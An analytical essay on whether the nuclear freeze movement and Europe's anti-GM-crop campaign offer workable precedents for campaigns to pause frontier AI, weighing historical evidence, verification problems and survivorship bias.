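In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the INF Treaty, which abolished both countries' land-based medium-range missiles. Historians disagree about how much credit the protesters deserve.

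The case that the nuclear freeze movement influenced Reagan rests largely on what his officials said. Wittner interviewed many of them for *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*. Robert McFarlane, later the national security adviser, recalled treating the freeze as a threat to the 1984 election and to funding for new weapons. He ran a White House group that sent officials around the country to argue against it, each making at least four appearances in 30 days. *The SDI*, a study of the movement and Reagan's missile shield, also dates this effort to spring 1982. That April, Reagan began to say that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought."

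Congress's control of funding gave the protesters some influence over policy as well as speeches. Congress eventually paid for only 50 MX missiles, far fewer than the administration wanted, and demanded serious arms talks in return. McFarlane told Wittner that he needed an arms control policy "worthy of the name" to get the funds. The New Leader's *Nuclear Arms Control*, written during the debate, warned that the movement could push the administration into talks on long-range weapons earlier than it wanted. Those talks began in mid-1982. Because the article was written before the outcome was known, it is less likely than the officials' memories to reflect hindsight.

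On the other side, George Bush, Reagan's vice-president and successor, said in 1992 that the administration had ignored the freeze campaigners and that "peace through strength" had worked. The historian John Lewis Gaddis has made a similar argument. In December 1983 NATO began installing new American missiles in Europe despite enormous protests there, and the 1987 treaty removed them in exchange for the Soviet ones. The best argument for Krauthammer's view is that a freeze in 1982 would have left the Soviet missiles in place and given America nothing to trade for them.

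But the new missiles did not lead to an agreement at first. Soviet negotiators walked out and the Soviet army deployed more missiles, as History News Network's *Did Reagan's Military Build-Up Really Lead to Victory in the Cold War?* describes. The two sides reached an agreement only after Gorbachev took power in 1985. Notes from a Soviet leadership meeting in February 1987 show him presenting a key concession as a response to world public opinion, which supports Wittner's argument. But Gorbachev also needed to cut military spending, and Reagan disliked nuclear weapons, so the two might have reached a deal without any protests.

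Wittner's *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement* draws much of its evidence from Europe. It reports that West European leaders were pressing Reagan to resume missile talks in early 1981, well before the New York march. Their own voters were demonstrating against missiles that would be based near their homes. The American freeze movement added pressure through Congress, but nobody can cleanly separate its effect from that of the European pressure.

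Peterson (2011) notes in *Peace through strength* that historians of Reagan tend to play down the threat the movement posed, while former members' memoirs dominate the movement's history, which is a reason to be wary of both camps. The testimony about the MX and the White House group is hard to dismiss, so the protesters probably changed how Reagan talked and how soon he negotiated. The evidence that they caused the treaty is much weaker.

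### How Europe turned against genetically modified crops

Scientists make a genetically modified (GM) crop by altering its DNA directly, often by adding a gene from another species. In the 1980s, when most Europeans had never heard of GM crops, small activist groups questioned their safety. *Go Mobilize*, a 2023 study that draws lessons for AI from this campaign, traces how opposition then spread within about three years.

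In March 1996 the British government, after years of saying that beef was safe, admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from eating beef from cattle with mad cow disease. The disease had nothing to do with genetic modification, but GM crops were arriving in Europe that same year, and the officials vouching for them had just lost the public's trust. In February 1997 scientists announced the birth of Dolly, the cloned sheep. Newspaper coverage became more hostile. Between 1996 and 1999 opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain.

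Shoppers had little reason to defend genetically modified crops. The modifications mostly helped farmers control weeds and insects, and made food slightly cheaper at best. Medicines made with similar techniques met much less resistance because patients could see what they gained.

Friends of the Earth and other groups handed out leaflets and asked supermarkets to drop GM ingredients. Chains lost almost nothing by agreeing and could advertise the decision, but they risked looking careless about food if they refused. Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, was the first to drop them, in March 1998, and the other major supermarkets had followed by spring 1999. Shoppers never had to organise a long boycott, because a few companies' buyers could close most of the market to GM ingredients.

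Several governments also banned crops that the European Union had already approved, often with Green parties in office or close to it. In June 1999 five countries said they would block further approvals. The EU approved no GM crops between 1998 and 2004, the years usually given for the unofficial moratorium, though *Go Mobilize* dates it from 1999 to 2002. The World Trade Organization ruled in 2006 that the delays had broken trade rules, but by then retailers did not want to sell the products. In 2018 European farmers grew about 100,000 hectares of GM crops, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

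The campaign did not need huge crowds. *Go Mobilize* found no protest in the late 1990s with tens of thousands of people, and O'Brien's *If You Plant It, They Will Come* reports that even in October 2003 a London march drew only about 1,000. Some activists also destroyed experimental crops, often secretly, to make research more expensive. The number of field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, but the moratorium would have discouraged trials anyway, so crop destruction can't explain the whole fall.

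### What the victory cost

Large scientific reviews have found no evidence that approved GM foods are more dangerous to eat than ordinary ones. The campaign won even though this evidence did not support its most frightening claim, and its success may have harmed people outside Europe.

Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies in 2014 and found that GM crops had raised yields by 22% and cut pesticide use by 37% on average. The gains were larger in poorer countries. Some African governments kept the crops out partly because they feared losing European customers. During a food crisis in 2002, Zambia refused GM maize offered as aid.

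Critics of such campaigns most often cite Golden Rice, which scientists genetically modified around 2000 to supply vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds hundreds of thousands of children a year. The Philippines did not approve the rice for farmers until 2021, and a court there halted it in 2024 after opponents sued. Opposition was only one cause of the delay. The first version also contained too little of the nutrient, and breeding the trait into local varieties took years.

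A British example shows how hard it is to measure what people lost because of such campaigns. The New Statesman described how activists threatened to destroy a trial of wheat that gave off an alarm scent to repel aphids. Police protected the field and the trial went ahead, but the wheat did not repel aphids outdoors. If the activists had destroyed the trial, critics could have listed the wheat among the useful crops that Europe never got.

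Marc Andreessen warns of the same kind of loss when he says that people will die if AI is slowed. Campaigners who expect AI to cause human extinction think a freeze would be worth that loss. People who doubt their forecast have good reason to ask how the freeze would end.

### Lovely's case for freezing AI

Garrison Lovely, a journalist who wrote the book *Obsolete*, argued for copying the nuclear freeze in The Nation on 25 September 2026. Lovely calls AI companies' effort to replace people with machines the "Obsoleting Project" and argues that stopping it doesn't require a new kind of politics. When employees of AI companies wrote a letter in July asking for tools to control the pace of AI, Lovely called it welcome but inadequate in an article headlined "We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence".

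Lovely attributes Forsberg's success to a demand that was simple, ambitious and binding on both sides. People without technical degrees could argue about it, so it opened a debate that specialists had dominated. It also attracted an unlikely coalition of pacifists, retired admirals, unions and people who wanted a balanced budget, and Catholic bishops gave it moral authority.

The nuclear freeze campaign is a strong argument for building a movement locally first. Its campaigners won votes in 59 Massachusetts towns before a million people marched, whereas AI campaigners began with a national walkout that drew a few dozen people at a typical site. Today, the closest equivalent to those town votes is the series of ballot measures against data centres, which asked people to decide a local issue.

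The comparison is weaker as evidence that a movement can bring about a halt, because the nuclear freeze movement never achieved one. Its campaigners also had a target that was easier to define, since a warhead is a distinct object. Forsberg called for a freeze by both the United States and the Soviet Union, but the slogan "Freeze AI Now" doesn't mention a second country. The Sanders and Casar bill is closer to her proposal because it would require the government to seek international agreements.

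### How well the precedents fit AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover early attempts to control nuclear technology, military strategy, international agreements and safety regulation. Protest movements are not among these topics, so campaigners who cite the nuclear freeze campaign as a precedent have little research to check the comparison against.

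| | Nuclear freeze | GM crops in Europe | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | None shown, but a food scare nearby | Hacking and harm to some users; extinction is a forecast |
| Who gains | Arms makers and the military | Farmers and seed companies | Companies, investors and ordinary users |
| Verification | Satellites could count missile silos | Laboratories could test food | Large data centres are visible, the work inside is not |
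| Who had to agree | Two governments | A few retailers and a blocking minority of governments | Several companies and at least two governments |
| Speed | Seven years from Forsberg's call to the first treaty | About three years from first imports to moratorium | New models every few months |

In 1982 people already knew that a nuclear bomb could destroy a city, whereas AI's dangers can feel abstract. Waging Nonviolence argued in 2025 that it might take a shocking event to mobilise people, as Chernobyl did for nuclear power. The GM campaign suggests that the shock can come from something unrelated to the technology, as long as it destroys trust in the people giving reassurances. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was a real shock involving AI, but it did not lead to mass protests. CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* warns against picturing AI as a sudden nuclear strike and argues that nuclear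 winter is a better comparison. If the damage is slow, campaigners would have no single event to organise around.

The biggest difference between AI and GM crops is that many people would miss ChatGPT, whereas European shoppers gave up nothing they valued by going without GM food. *Go Mobilize* replies that a halt to training new models would leave existing ones running. Users would therefore lose little at first, but more each year as they went without improvements.

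In 2023, *Go Mobilize* also doubted that pressure from customers could stop AI development, because companies were spending on future models without expecting a quick profit. But Anthropic now has public shareholders, who will notice if large customers leave. School systems, universities and hospitals could act as the supermarkets did, since one decision covers thousands of users. New York City's ban on generative AI for younger pupils is one example, but Cal State renewed its OpenAI contract despite protests.

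Researchers disagree about whether governments could check that rivals were obeying a freeze. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to limit the scale of training and ban dangerous research. Checking compliance is central to the plan because the countries don't trust each other. A speaker in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* compares closing a data centre under inspection with scrapping missiles under the later nuclear treaties. The National Institute for Public Policy argues that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, and that AI, as a general-purpose capability, can't be counted that way.

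Both positions have some merit. Inspectors could probably find the largest data centres, because these need huge amounts of power. They would have much more trouble telling a forbidden training run from permitted work on the same chips, or detecting a better training method that needs fewer chips. GM food was easier to police than either weapons or AI, because laboratories could test the food on sale.

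A freeze also preserves the leader's advantage. Reagan objected that a nuclear freeze would preserve a Soviet advantage, and China could make the same complaint about an American lead in AI. According to Hatz, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear technology, because it seemed designed to protect American dominance. The National Institute for Public Policy instead fears that China would slow everyone else down while it caught up. Which fear is justified depends on whether inspections work.

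European campaigners didn't need a treaty because they could win in one country at a time, and the strictest governments then moved the rest of the EU towards stricter rules. *Go Mobilize* argues that American states probably couldn't do this with frontier AI, because a company could move its training elsewhere. New York has already weakened its AI safety law to bring it closer to California's weaker one.

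Irreplaceable has given itself about three and a half years to win federal rules, slightly longer than the GM campaign needed. But Europe acted before its farmers depended on GM crops. AI companies already have paying customers, and the number of people who would lose from new rules grows with each year the campaign takes.

AI companies also have more money than earlier campaigns' opponents did. A reader of *Efficacy of AI Activism*, an essay on earlier attempts to restrain technologies, objected that none of those campaigns faced companies able to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, or governments so worried about falling behind. *Go Mobilize* judged the AI lobby weaker than the biotechnology lobby of the 1990s, which spent over $140 million in the United States between 1998 and 2003. That judgement is out of date, since Leading the Future raised more than $100 million for the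 2026 elections alone, although that was campaign money and not lobbying.

In 2023, *Go Mobilize* identified no clear political allies for a pause and gave this as the main reason for pessimism. That obstacle has since shrunk. By late 2026, a senator and a representative had sponsored a bill for a pause.

### The campaigns nobody remembers

People choose precedents from campaigns they have heard of, and they have mostly heard of the ones that grew. Suppose, for illustration, that activists start 100 campaigns against technologies and four become famous. All four had a simple demand, so simplicity looks like the secret. If 50 of the forgotten 96 had one too, the chance of success with a simple demand was:

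4 ÷ (4 + 50) ≈ 7%

Simplicity would still have helped in this example, since no campaign without it succeeded. But an organiser who studied only the four famous campaigns would expect to win, even though the odds were about 13 to one against.

The American campaign against GM crops involved the same technology and some of the same organisations as the European one, but it was defeated. American regulators approved the crops early and farmers planted them widely. In 2012 Californians narrowly rejected a ballot measure that would only have required labels. Vermont's labelling law took effect in July 2016, but within the month Congress had overridden it with a weaker national rule. For American campaigns on AI, this defeat is at least as relevant a precedent as the victory in Europe.
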